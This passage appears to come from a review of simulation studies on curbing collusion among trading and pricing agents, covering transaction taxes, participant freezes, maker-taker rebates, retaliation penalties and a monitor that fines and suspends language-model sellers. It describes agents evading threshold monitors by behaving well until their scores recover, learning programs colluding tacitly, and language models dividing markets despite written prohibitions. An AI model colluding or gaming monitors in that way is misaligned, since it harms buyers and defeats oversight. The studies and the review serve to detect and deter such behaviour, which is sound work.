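| 5% | 0.297 | 121.05 | 127.4 |
| 10% | 0.300 | 108.50 | 120.6 |
| 15% | 0.304 | 98.74 | 116.2 |
| 20% | 0.307 | 90.79 | 113.5 |
| 30% | 0.313 | 72.40 | 103.4 |

Reported welfare falls by 47 per cent between the first row and the last. The fall is 24 per cent when tax revenue is included, so about half of the apparent loss would be money transferred as tax. If the tax instead applies to the payment between the parties, the published figures are not enough to calculate the revenue.

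Aiersilan and Savitt describe the tax as "a pure deadweight loss in this regime". Deadweight loss normally means surplus that nobody receives, which excludes tax revenue. The distinction seems to matter in a smaller companion experiment, where a 15 per cent tax reduced welfare from 165.1 to 140.0, or by 15.2 per cent. Removing 15 per cent of everyone's payoff, with no change in trade, would have reduced it to 140.3. Aiersilan and Savitt attribute the fall to a drop in the number of interactions, but the tax itself would account for almost all of it, leaving little for such a drop to explain.

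In the main sweep, toxicity rose with the tax, so the tax changed more than the bookkeeping. The increase is small, but the difference between the lowest and highest tax rates is about twice the spread between seeds at the highest rate. If neither the agents nor the market had responded to the tax, toxicity would have been the same in every row, as it was when ρ changed. The tax must therefore have affected which interactions went ahead. Aiersilan and Savitt do not explain how, and they say they left parts of the model under-specified, including the rules for accepting interactions.

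### A freeze that works at one threshold

The freeze sweep shows a stranger pattern. The last column, again calculated from the study's payoff formula, gives the surplus of an average accepted interaction minus the expected harm to outsiders, ignoring taxes and reputation.

| Freeze threshold | Toxicity | Reported welfare | Net value per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38.21 | 0.16 |
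| 0.35 | 0.300 | 108.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 143.88 | 0.17 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 146.99 | 0.21 |
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 146.99 | 0.21 |

Toxicity is lowest at a threshold of 0.35 and highest at 0.20, even though a tighter threshold removes more of the worst agents. This is probably because the honest agents average about 0.26. A threshold of 0.35 mostly removes the worst agents, while 0.20 would also freeze honest ones, and the market would lose good interactions along with the bad. Aiersilan and Savitt write that low thresholds sacrifice welfare "for minimal toxicity gains", but the 0.20 threshold did not reduce toxicity.

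The results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.80 are identical, including the spread between seeds, so raising the threshold evidently changed nothing in any of the five runs. Most likely no agent's recent toxicity ever reached 0.65, so the toxicity rule never took effect in either row. Alternatively, the worst agents may have crossed both thresholds at the same moment.

The dip in welfare at a threshold of 0.35 is about three times the spread between seeds, so it is probably a real feature of this simulated market. Whether the dip was worth accepting depends on the harm that reported welfare leaves out. Loosening the threshold from 0.35 to 0.65 raised welfare by 35 per cent but nearly halved the net value of an average interaction. The looser market would need almost twice as many interactions to produce the same total net value, which the smaller rise in payoffs makes unlikely. By this estimate,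 the strict threshold was better, although the agents earned less under it.

The freeze could reduce toxicity here and the tax could not because the agents were scripted. A freeze can deter agents from bad conduct or simply keep bad agents out, and keeping them out works even if no agent changes its behavior in response. A tax that falls equally on every interaction doesn't keep out any particular agents, so it can work only by changing what agents choose to do, and scripted agents don't make choices.

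### Strict governance against the baseline

Aiersilan and Savitt most emphasize a comparison of two whole scenarios, one with strict governance and a baseline with no tax, freeze or audits. Welfare was 40.2 per cent lower under strict governance (108.50 against 181.38), while toxicity was 0.300 in both. They conclude that the rules extracted value without materially improving safety in this configuration.

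However, the two markets differ in more than their rules. The baseline has five agents: three honest ones, one opportunist and one deceiver. The strict scenario adds a second opportunist and an adversary. It also has larger gains and losses, more harm per bad interaction, and a higher reward for reputation.

Adding an adversary should make a market more toxic, so if the strict scenario was only as toxic as the baseline, its rules may have offset the effect of a worse population. The freeze sweep supports this reading. With the freeze threshold loosened to 0.65 or more and the other rules still in place, the strict population had a toxicity of 0.327. The tight freeze lowered it to 0.300, the same as the baseline.

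Those two rows of the sweep give a fairer estimate of the freeze's effect because they share the same agents and payoffs. In them, the tight freeze reduced welfare by 26 per cent and toxicity by 8 per cent. The effect of the whole package of rules can't be estimated this way, because no reported run has the strict population with all of its rules turned off.

### Agents that play to the threshold

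Agents can respond to a fixed threshold by staying just on the right side of it. Aiersilan and Savitt tested this with "threshold dancers", which are scripted to adjust their behaviour to avoid a freeze. They combined three of these with two honest agents and three cautious agents that copied their partners. This scenario produced the highest welfare of the seven scenarios (354.80), but its toxicity was elevated (0.353) and it failed the study's safety criteria with every seed. Aiersilan and Savitt take this as evidence that agents can exploit a threshold and that a market also needs continuous measures.

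The general point is plausible, but this scenario demonstrates it poorly. The paper's discussion section places the dancers just below a freeze threshold of about 0.35, but its table of settings lists the threshold for this scenario as 0.80. The average toxicity of 0.353 is far below that, so the agents may have had no need to dance. Another difficulty is that the dancers in the appendix aim for a value of p just above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, that would mean a toxicity just under 0.20, which is lower than the average honest agent's. The result is at least as consistent with a threshold too loose to matter as with one that clever agents evaded.

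Another kind of evasion appears in the "red team" scenario, which sets four honest agents against four adversaries. Two of the adversaries respond to a freeze by briefly behaving well until their scores recover, then go back to doing harm. After an early phase of exploitation, all interactions in this market stopped, which Aiersilan and Savitt attribute to the safety mechanisms locking agents out. A rule meant to stop individual participants had in effect become a trading halt. They report no run of this market without the freeze, so we cannot tell whether the adversaries would have ruined it anyway.

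### What any of this says about collusion

The population used in the two sweeps included only one adversary, along with two opportunists and a deceiver, and nothing in their published scripts makes them work together. The market therefore had no colluding group for the tax or the freeze to break up, whatever other effects they had.

Aiersilan and Savitt built a separate scenario for collusion, with three honest agents, two opportunists and three adversaries. According to the project's software page, SWARM's adversarial agents coordinate with allies. The market had a 5 per cent tax, a freeze threshold of 0.60 and the simulator's detector for agents that deal with each other unusually often. Toxicity spiked in the early epochs, as the detector began to act.

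The paper and the project's summary pages report this scenario only with the tax and the freeze in place. Without a run of the same eight agents under neither instrument, we can't tell whether the tax or the freeze reduced the harm or whether the detector alone did. They also report no experiment that varies the tax and the freeze together in a colluding population. The project lists its own write-up, *Collusion Dynamics and Network Resilience*, but describes its subject as the effect of network structure.

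On the same software page, SWARM calls collusion detection "the critical lever" and puts the threshold for market collapse between 37.5 and 50 per cent adversaries. Those shares match two of the paper's scenarios. Adversaries make up three of the eight agents in the collusion scenario and four of the eight in the red-team scenario, which collapsed. But the red-team scenario also had cleverer adversaries, different payoffs and random audits, so the claim about detection is weak if it is based on these two scenarios. It may be based on other runs, since the project refers to 11 scenarios in all.

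The adversaries may also not be colluding in the sense that matters here, which requires that they jointly gain at others' expense. They are scripted to maximise harm. In the collusion scenario, any interaction with p below one third has a negative surplus, so they lose more as they do more harm. Two allies who deal with each other also earn no more surplus than two strangers with the same p. A ring could profit only through the reputation bonus, which has its highest weight in this scenario. That would be a form of ring trading, but Aiersilan and Savitt do not report whether the adversaries gained from it.

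Price collusion would be even harder to detect with these measures. Suppose that two agents sell good work and agree to charge 0.30 more for it. The quality is unchanged, so task progress, rework and verification stay the same, and toxicity rises only if the overcharged customers become less engaged. Welfare also stays the same, because the seller gains the extra 0.30 that the buyer loses. The model has no demand curve through which a higher price would drive customers away, and no Nash or monopoly price to compare it with. A perfect cartel could therefore look the same as a competitive market on these measures, and a fall in toxicity would not show that prices had fallen.

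### Agents that cannot respond

The main limitation, which Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge, is that their agents treat taxes, freezes and audits as "mere accounting penalties" and cannot change their policies in response. The tax's failure to improve behaviour is therefore largely an assumption of the model rather than a finding about taxes. Adding a true ring to the tax sweep would not have solved this, because scripted partners would keep trading with each other even if the tax cost them more than the ring was worth.

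A companion experiment, built with the general agent-based simulation toolkit Mesa, combined a full charge for harm with an acceptance threshold that adjusted over time. Compared with a fixed threshold, toxicity fell by 34 per cent and welfare rose by 137 per cent. The difference in welfare was more than eleven times the typical variation between runs, so the effect is very consistent within the simulation, but this does not show how large it would be in a real market.

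The experiment shows that a charge that brings no improvement under one set of rules can accompany a large improvement under another. It is weaker evidence for a transaction tax, for two reasons. First, part of the improvement may come from the acceptance threshold alone. A stricter threshold removes the worst interactions from the average, so toxicity falls even if no agent behaves better. Second, Aiersilan and Savitt say that welfare recovers when agents can learn to improve their work after a rejection, but they do not report how much each change contributed.

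The other reason is that a charge for harm increases the reward for careful work, while a tax on every trade does not. An agent in the baseline market that could raise p from 0.7 to 0.8 by working more carefully would increase its half of the surplus by 0.15. If it also had to pay for half of the harm it caused, it would save another 0.10, so careful work would be worth 0.25. A fixed tax on each interaction is the same either way and leaves the reward at 0.15. A tax of 10 per cent on payoffs reduces it to 0.135. Such taxes would give even agents that learned perfectly no additional reason to do better work, and might slightly reduce the reward for it.

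A freeze is closer to the charge for harm, because an agent can avoid it by keeping its toxicity down. Learning agents might therefore respond to a freeze much more than the scripted agents did. They could improve their work, or discover the trick in the last row of the first table and satisfy their customers without doing any work.

### Trials with language models

Aiersilan and Savitt also connected the simulator to language models, all released in 2024, and present the results as a sign that the governance layer carries over to such agents without modification. In one trial, characters run by Llama 3.1 8B made 305 proposals, about eight times as many as scripted agents, and earned almost the same payoff (0.544 against 0.551). In another, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet adversarial instructions in 54 episodes and looked for signs of worse behaviour. None of their 19 comparisons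 was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

In a third trial, GPT-4o Mini faced deceptive partners in a market and turned down about 73 of 80 possible deals. Aiersilan and Savitt interpret this as the rational caution that economists expect of buyers who cannot tell good sellers from bad. They give no comparable figure for a market of honest partners, so the model may turn down most deals whether or not its partners are deceptive.

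The Claude trial also revealed a flaw in the toxicity measure. Agents explicitly told to be safe scored slightly worse than the others, because the scoring program counted their wary language as a lack of cooperation. A freeze based on such scores could stop the most careful participants first.

Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that their budget kept these samples too small for general conclusions. The three trials show that the simulator can score what a language model does. They did not vary the tax or the freeze in any of the trials, so they did not test whether either one would change a language-model agent's behavior.

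## Simulations with learning algorithms

Unlike scripted agents, learning programs can change their behavior when a charge or penalty changes what they earn. Experiments with them suggest that a remedy's effect depends on why the programs collude. In the experiment that came closest to testing a per-trade charge, trading became cheaper in some settings and more expensive in others. A penalty on retaliation removed almost all of the collusive profit, but a market operator could not impose it without access to the programs' training.

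### How informed traders learn to hold back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which a few traders know what an asset is worth. In each round, these informed traders see the value of a new asset and place their orders, while noise traders buy or sell at random. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and sets the price, which rises with the total. Other investors, called information-insensitive, buy when the price is below the asset's average value and sell when it is above, without trying to learn from the price.

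A large order from an informed trader moves the price towards the asset's true value, which reduces the profit on every unit the informed traders buy. They therefore face the same problem as the two sellers in the earlier example who choose how much to bring to market. If the effect of orders on the price is fixed, two colluding traders each order three quarters of what they would if they competed, and each earns an eighth more. Because they trade less on what they know, prices stay further from true values, which costs the other investors money.

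Dou and colleagues used Q-learning. Each program chose among 15 order sizes based on the previous price and the values of the previous and current assets. Its table held 46,500 estimates, one for each order size in each of 3,100 possible situations. The programs earned more than competitive profits in a wide range of conditions, for two reasons.

With little noise trading and many information-insensitive investors, the programs learned a price trigger. They limited their trading as long as the price stayed close to what joint restraint would produce, and traded competitively after it strayed far from that level. Traders cannot see each other's orders, so they can detect cheating only through the price. Heavy noise trading hides cheating because a random burst of buying moves the price just as a partner's large order would. The scheme also fails when there are few information-insensitive investors,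 because informed traders must then trade so cautiously to keep their advantage that the price reveals little about what each of them did. Dou and colleagues prove that rational traders could not sustain a price trigger under either condition.

The programs still made high profits there because they had learned to avoid large orders. The profit on a large order depends heavily on what the noise traders do. After poor results, a program lowers its estimate for that order and stops placing it, so it never corrects an estimate that is too low. After good results, it keeps placing the order until the results average out or a bad run makes it stop. The programs therefore gradually abandon large orders and keep using small ones, an effect called over-pruning. Over-pruning is stronger in programs that give more weight to new results. In the main experiments each new result had a weight of 1 per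 cent, so a result lost half its influence after about 69 further updates of the same estimate.

The two kinds of collusion respond differently to market conditions:

| | Price trigger | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise trading | More collusion | Less collusion |
| More weight on future profit | More collusion | Little change |
| Main losers | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |

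The first row suggests that if a transaction tax drove away noise traders, it would weaken collusion that came from over-pruning but strengthen collusion that relied on a price trigger, because cheating would be easier to spot. This is an inference, since the model does not include a tax.

### Punishment or poor exploration

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, raised a similar doubt about programs that operate batteries. A few of these programs traded a storable good, instructed only to maximise profit and given only past prices and payoffs. They soon made decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that the cause could be imperfect exploration, meaning that the programs had not tried enough alternatives, rather than great sophistication.

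Calvano and colleagues had an answer to this doubt, because their programs cut prices when a rival did. But that reaction may not be what keeps prices high. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (Lillo and Macrì, 2026) reviews work in which high prices and apparent punishment both arise from how programs explore and learn, with no causal link between them. Such apparent collusion can occur even among programs that have no memory or give little weight to future profit. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2026) adds that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter to the firm using it. That objection is weaker in financial markets, where programs may interact millions of times in a short period.

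One way to separate the explanations is to look at more than profits. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, propose three tests for programs that bid on behalf of power stations:

- When one program is forced to pursue immediate profit, do its rivals lower their bids for a while and then raise them again?
- Do prices fall if the programs are retrained with a short memory and little concern for the future?
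- Does a deviation pay at first, but leave the program worse off once the others have adjusted?

They found some markets in which high profits came with signs of tacit collusion and others in which the case was weaker.

A remedy that disrupts threats will not help if the programs have simply never learned that competing is profitable; they need to learn better. Abada and Lambin report that a regulator may be able to restore good outcomes by enforcing decentralised learning or by intervening while the programs learn. An exchange would find this difficult if its members trained their software privately.

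Better software may not solve the problem by itself either. Dou and colleagues let their programs choose a setting that controls how accurately they learn. The programs could all settle on a less accurate setting, even though a program that alone switched to a more accurate one could have earned more.

A participant freeze might even make over-pruning worse. A freeze gives a Q-learning program a series of rounds without profit, which lowers its estimate of the value of whatever it did just before. If the monitor reacts to unusually large orders, the programs will probably learn to avoid the aggressive trading that competition requires. A false alarm could also have a lasting effect, because a program that abandons an order after one costly freeze may never try it again.

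### A fee on one side and a rebate on the other

Han (2022), in *Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?*, tested trading fees on two Q-learning programs that act as market makers, posting prices at which investors can buy and sell. A maker's margin, which Han calls the spread, is the distance between its posted price and the middle of the market. Each maker could concentrate its orders one, two, three or four ticks from the middle, a tick being the smallest price step. Wider spreads earned more per share but attracted fewer investors.

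Many exchanges charge the investor a fee on each share and pay part of it to the maker as a rebate, which is in effect a negative charge. Han set the fee 0.05 ticks per share above the rebate, and the exchange kept the difference. He used simulation partly because a court had stopped a planned American trial of such fees.

Han ran each setting 20 times. His "net fee" is the spread plus the rebate, but an investor pays 0.05 more than this when the scheme is in force. The quoted spread and the investor's full cost in the table are calculated from his averages. All prices are in ticks, and orders are per maker per round on one side of the market.

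| Discount factor | Rebate | Quoted spread | Net fee | Investor's cost | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 1.887 | 1.887 | 1.887 | 9.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.692 | 1.792 | 1.842 | 8.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 1.007 | 1.207 | 1.257 | 11.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 1.004 | 1.304 | 1.354 | 11.0 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1.887 | 1.887 | 1.887 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 1.848 | 1.948 | 1.998 | 7.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 1.840 | 2.040 | 2.090 | 6.6 |
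| 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.023 | 1.523 | 1.573 | 9.1 |

At a discount factor of 0.95, a rebate of 0.2 reduced the spread to almost one tick and cut the investor's cost by a third. A larger rebate could not reduce the spread further, so it only added to the cost. At a discount factor of 0.99, the same rebate barely moved the spread, and investors, who paid the fee on top of the spread, placed 27 per cent fewer orders. Han concludes that regulators may need a minimum rebate as well as the usual cap on fees.

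The market without fees contained no cartel, so the drop from 1.887 to 1.207 does not show a fee breaking one up. When both makers in that market quote two ticks, each earns 34.2 a round, against 26.5 when both quote one, and neither gains by changing its quote alone. The wide spread is therefore both the Nash equilibrium of a single round and the outcome with the highest joint profit. Because these two benchmarks are the same, the profit index cannot be calculated without dividing by zero.

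With a rebate of 0.1, a maker in the one-round game gains by undercutting a rival that quotes two ticks, so the wide spread is no longer an equilibrium. That spread still gives the highest joint profit, and at a discount factor of 0.95 the makers kept to it in 80 per cent of runs. The rebate thus turned a competitive outcome into a supra-competitive one. Programs that ignored future profit quoted close to one tick under the same rebate, as the theory of tacit collusion predicts. But Han did not test whether the makers punished each other, so he calls the result cooperation rather than collusion.

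Raising the rebate from 0.1 to 0.2 provides better evidence that a payment can end such cooperation. The increase made undercutting more rewarding, and programs with a discount factor of 0.95 stopped quoting the wide spread. Programs with a discount factor of 0.99 still quoted it at a rebate of 0.2, but not at 0.5.

Even this is weak evidence about a transaction tax. Only the 0.05 the exchange keeps resembles a tax, and Han held that constant while varying the rebate. The rest of the scheme is a transfer from investors to makers. If makers could quote any price, they could lower their quotes by exactly the rebate, leaving everyone's payments unchanged. The transfer matters in this market because makers have to change their quotes in whole ticks.

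Han also reversed the scheme, charging makers 0.15, 0.45 or 0.75 per share and paying investors all but 0.05 of the charge. The makers went on quoting about two ticks, so the charge did not narrow their spreads. Investors' costs fell only because of the payments, and orders rose from 9.0 to as many as 15.7. Multiplying the average margin by the average number of orders suggests that the largest charge left the makers with about 16 per cent more income, before the cost of holding stock.

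An exchange would also struggle to choose the right rebate. The rebate of 0.2 that worked at a discount factor of 0.95 stopped working when the asset's price became 50% more volatile, and the makers returned to spreads of almost two ticks. The rebate also lost much of its effect when the makers became more reluctant to hold stock.

Adding market makers lowered quotes more than most of the fees did. With no fees, four makers quoted 1.877 ticks on average, six quoted 1.061 and eight quoted 1.004. A rebate in the larger markets would only have raised investors' costs. Han does not give the payoffs for six makers, so the extra makers may have lowered quotes by changing the one-round equilibrium rather than by ending any cooperation. Han (2021) had earlier proved in *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* that, with simpler programs without memory, spreads need not fall to the lowest level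 even with an unlimited number of makers.

### A penalty on retaliation itself

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, propose a method called CURB that directly targets threats of retaliation. It changes how the programs learn without changing the rules of the market. CURB compares the prices a program charges after its rival cuts prices with the prices it charges otherwise. The bigger the difference, the more CURB deducts from the program's reward.

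Suppose a seller chooses between a high price and a low one. It charges the high price 90 per cent of the time when its rival has kept its price up, but only 20 per cent of the time when its rival has cut its price. The difference between the two patterns is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. CURB multiplies this difference by a chosen penalty strength, so at a strength of 0.2 the seller loses 14 per cent of its monopoly profit each round. In the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, that is about two fifths of what the seller gains from full collusion.

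The penalty cannot stop two sellers from each charging the monopoly price regardless of what the other does, because neither is retaliating. So every hundred rounds, CURB also gives each program five invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival and nothing bad follows.

Sivachandran and Paleja tested the method in Calvano and colleagues' market. The profit index was 0.88 without the method and 0.003 with it at a penalty strength of 0.2. A strength of 0.05 had almost no effect, and a market with three sellers needed a strength of 0.5. The penalty alone partly reduced collusion, and the invented experiences alone barely reduced it. The method also worked when sellers chose quantities and when neural networks replaced the tables of estimates.

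These results support the view that retaliation helps keep Q-learning prices high, but they are not conclusive, because the full effect also required telling the programs that undercutting is profitable. The accompanying theorem covers only two sellers. It guarantees that no punishment scheme remains at a stable outcome, but not that this outcome is competitive. It also requires a penalty strength at least as large as the range of possible profits, which in this market is about one monopoly profit, twice the strongest penalty in the experiments.

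CURB would have nothing to penalise in a market where over-pruning kept trading low. Sivachandran and Paleja say it is an open question whether CURB is useful against collusion that involves no punishment. CURB also has to run inside the trading programs, so an operator can impose it only if it can control its members' software.

A platform could more easily change which seller buyers see than how the sellers' programs learn. Sivachandran and Paleja compared CURB with two rules that give sellers prominence, one based on their current prices and the other on their past prices as well. They trained programs under each rule, then lifted it and measured the profit index, which was 0.07 for the first rule and 0.04 for the second. Both rules came close to CURB's result, though they left the two sellers with unequal prices.

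### Forcing a trader to cheat

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) looked for punishment among trained language models and Q-learning programs. Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one participant in the copy to deviate for one round, and compared its rival's next move in the two versions. Both versions used the same random draws wherever possible, so that any difference came from the deviation. They counted a response as punishment only if it was stronger than the response of a rival with no interest in punishing and the deviation was not profitable.

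This allowance matters when sellers set prices. When a rival cuts its price, even a seller that only maximises its current profit lowers its own price by 29 to 44 per cent of the rival's cut. The Q-learning sellers lowered theirs by 130 per cent of the cut, and the seller that deviated lost money. This agrees with Calvano and colleagues, although Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed that a better-planned deviation can be profitable.

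In a market for an asset whose value only they knew, Q-learning traders held back 86 per cent as much as a cartel would. But when one was forced to deviate, the others did not respond, and the deviator's profit rose by 23 per cent of a round's competitive profit. Programs that ignored the future, and so could not be deterred by punishment, traded even less. Tran and Yu attribute the restraint to over-pruning. It disappeared when they also updated the estimates for orders the programs had not placed.

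With little noise trading, cheating drew a weak response but was still profitable. This does not refute the price trigger that Dou and colleagues found, because that scheme depends on information-insensitive investors, and the market Tran and Yu describe has none.

None of the language models that Tran and Yu trained against copies of themselves learned to punish. One small model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned to order exactly as many units as the asset's value. In a market with heavy noise trading, it earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would. But it did not react when a rival deviated, and it traded the same way when it was alone, so its cartel-level profit came from a fixed rule that happened to suit that market. By Tran and Yu's formula, the same rule would count as much more aggressive than competitive trading in a market with half the noise.

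Tran and Yu also trained the model to set prices against scripted rivals. It learned to keep its price high against a rival that copied its last price, and to match the cuts of a rival that often undercut it. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself, and both kinds of pair earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. In the pair trained against the copying rival, a model forced to cut its price by 10 per cent gained 39 per cent of a round's competitive profit, because the other model did not respond. In the pair trained against the undercutting rival, the same cut lost the deviator 18 per cent. Someone monitoring only prices or profits could not tell the two pairs apart.

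Even in the second pair, the punishment was fragile. Only four of the nine models trained against the undercutting rival enforced high prices when paired with their copies, and price cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable. None of the nine learned to start the price war that would have deterred the rival, although it would have been profitable. Each tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to undercutting. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they had thirty times as much experience. Poor exploration can therefore prevent collusion as well as cause it.

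Models that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train rarely punished either. No trader punished unless told to, and among the sellers only GPT-5.2 punished. It matched a 10 per cent price cut in full and reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters and far less practice than the Q-learning programs, so larger models or longer training could still produce punishment.

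## Fines and suspension for language-model sellers

The language models that Tran and Yu studied faced no punishment from outside the market. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues stated their deterrence condition for an experiment with an outside enforcer, a program that monitors two language-model sellers, warns and fines them and, as a last resort, suspends them for a few rounds. The suspension is a participant freeze applied to sellers that can change their behaviour in response.

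Under the threat of fines and suspension, the language-model sellers divided the market between them much less often. However, the program suspended a seller only 12 times in 90 runs, and the published results do not show whether buyers paid less.

### Two firms that can divide a market

The market comes from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), in which two firms sell the same two products. Each round, each firm chooses how many units of each product to sell, up to 100 in total. A product's price is 100 minus half the number of units of it that the two firms sell combined. One firm makes product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, while the other makes A for 50 and B for 40.

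Under these formulas, which also give the market figures below, each competing firm would sell about 47 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products would sell for 63.33, and each firm would earn 1,444 a round. In a cartel, each firm would sell only the product it makes more cheaply. It would sell 60 units at a price of 70 and earn 1,800 a round.

This is market division, a form of collusion in which firms stay out of each other's markets. A firm that broke the arrangement by also selling 20 units of its rival's product would earn 2,000 until the rival responded. If the rival responded by competing permanently, the critical discount factor would be 0.36, so patient firms could easily keep the arrangement going.

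Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o make the firms' decisions for 50 rounds, with instructions to maximise profit. The firms were not told how long the game would last or how many competitors they had, and they could not communicate. In all ten runs with unequal costs, the firms specialised more than would be expected under competition. In eight of those runs, they settled at roughly 80 units of the product that was cheaper to make and 5 of the other. With equal costs, they split their output roughly evenly between the two products.

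### From a warning to a suspension

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran this market with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, making six pairings. They compared the enforcement regime with two others. One had no rules, and the other added a notice to each firm's prompt prohibiting collusion, market division and the restriction of output.

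In that regime, an ordinary program with no language model in it checks the firms' quantities for four warning signs:

- both firms change their output sharply in the same direction;
- the two firms' quantities stay unusually similar for several rounds;
- one firm dominates the sales of a product;
- a firm concentrates its output on one product.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the thresholds from theory and refined them in pilot runs, preferring to miss some collusion rather than flag honest firms. They do not publish the thresholds. When the program detects a possible violation, it can move a firm through a graduated series of sanctions.

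| Status | Consequence | Way back to Active |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | – |
| Warning | A public notice, with no financial penalty | Expires after a set time |
| Fined | A fine of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | A period of good conduct, or credits |
| Suspended | No sales for a set time, for example five rounds | Expires after a set time |

A firm earns a credit after two consecutive rounds of improvement and can use it to lower its fine by one level. It gets no reduction while market concentration, measured as the sum of the two firms' squared market shares, is above 0.65. This measure is 0.5 when the two firms sell equal amounts and 1 when one firm sells everything. It would be 0.54 if the firms in this market competed.

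Every round, each firm receives a notice with its own status, its rival's status, the kinds of conduct under surveillance and advice on recovery. The published examples all advise firms to "Diversify across commodities".

One of these notices went to a GPT-5 Mini firm in round 25. It listed the firm as penalised at a rate of 100 per cent of profits, although the firm's last fine, of $1,442, was in round 11. The firm had paid $3,028.20 in total, while its rival was not being penalised. The program can evidently penalise one firm alone, even though market division requires two.

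### How the collusion tier works

The main outcome is a "collusion tier" from 0 to 4, based on specialisation and concentration. Specialisation is the difference between the quantities a firm sells of the two products, divided by their sum. It is 0 for a firm that sells equal amounts, 0.27 for a competing firm in this market and 1 for a firm that sells only one product. The tier uses each measure's proportional excess over its competitive level, so a specialisation of 0.54, twice the competitive level, counts as an excess of about 1. The more specialised of the two firms determines the score.

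The last column below shows each tier as the share of a firm's output that goes to its favoured product, assuming both firms specialise equally. In that case the specialisation thresholds alone decide the tier.

| Tier | Excess specialisation | Excess concentration | Share of favoured product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no evidence | 0 or less | and 0 or less | 64% or less |
| 1, mild | Any positive excess | or any positive excess | 64–67% |
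| 2, moderate | Above 0.25 | or above 0.15 | 67–74% |
| 3, strong | Above 0.75 | or above 0.50 | 74–84% |
| 4, severe | Above 1.50 | or above 0.80 | Above 84% |

Somewhat lower values also count as strong or severe if both measures are high. A firm that competes but varies its output a little will usually score 1. No run in any of the three regimes scored 0, so 1 was in practice the lowest score.

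### Less division in every pairing

Each regime had 90 runs, 15 for each pairing.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs at tier 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Runs at tier 2 | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Runs at tier 3 | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Runs at tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement cut severe division from 45 runs to 5. Without rules, the average firm put about 78 per cent of its output into its favoured product. Under enforcement it put in 65 per cent, which is almost the competitive share. The mean tier also fell in every pairing.

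| Pairing | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast with itself | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini with itself | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Runs of the same pairing tend to be similar, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also ran a test treating each pairing as a single observation. If enforcement made no difference, all six pairings would move in the same direction only 1 time in 32. The evidence is a little weaker than that because the six pairings share three models. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a change this large and consistent.

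The written prohibition had no reliable effect. It helped when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but GPT-5 Mini divided the market more when told not to. Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, told a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 to avoid collusion in the two-seller pricing market of Calvano and colleagues. Its average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90, close to the monopoly price. The profit index fell from 0.44 to 0.19, but only because the model priced so erratically that it hurt its own profits as well as its customers. Similar instructions worked better with GPT-5.4, so the failure of written rules may depend on the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a warning reduced high prices less than a charge for expected damages did.

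### What the freeze contributed

The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines in the 90 enforcement runs, with at least one sanction in 81 of them. It also granted 30 credits, of which firms used 24. It imposed 12 suspensions, so in at least 78 runs no firm was suspended. If each suspension lasted five rounds, firms spent at most 1.3 per cent of their time suspended.

Suspensions were rare because the rules also required signs of coordination to persist for long enough, and the program rejected 244 suspension requests on that ground. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues present this as a deliberate preference for sanctions that are easier to reverse.

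That caution may have been good for buyers. As in the simpler market described earlier, suspending one firm would benefit its rival, which could then sell both products alone. The rival would profit most by selling 55 units of its cheaper product at 72.50 and 45 of the other at 77.50. It would earn 3,025 a round, more than twice its competitive profit, while buyers' gains would be less than half their competitive level.

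The threat of suspension might still have mattered, because it appears in every published notice. But the experiment cannot separate its effect from those of detection, notices, fines and credits, because the regime introduced them all together. Before the main runs, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied the fines, the timing and number of credits, and how long a firm stayed at a given penalty level. They do not report the results, and they do not list suspension among the features they varied.

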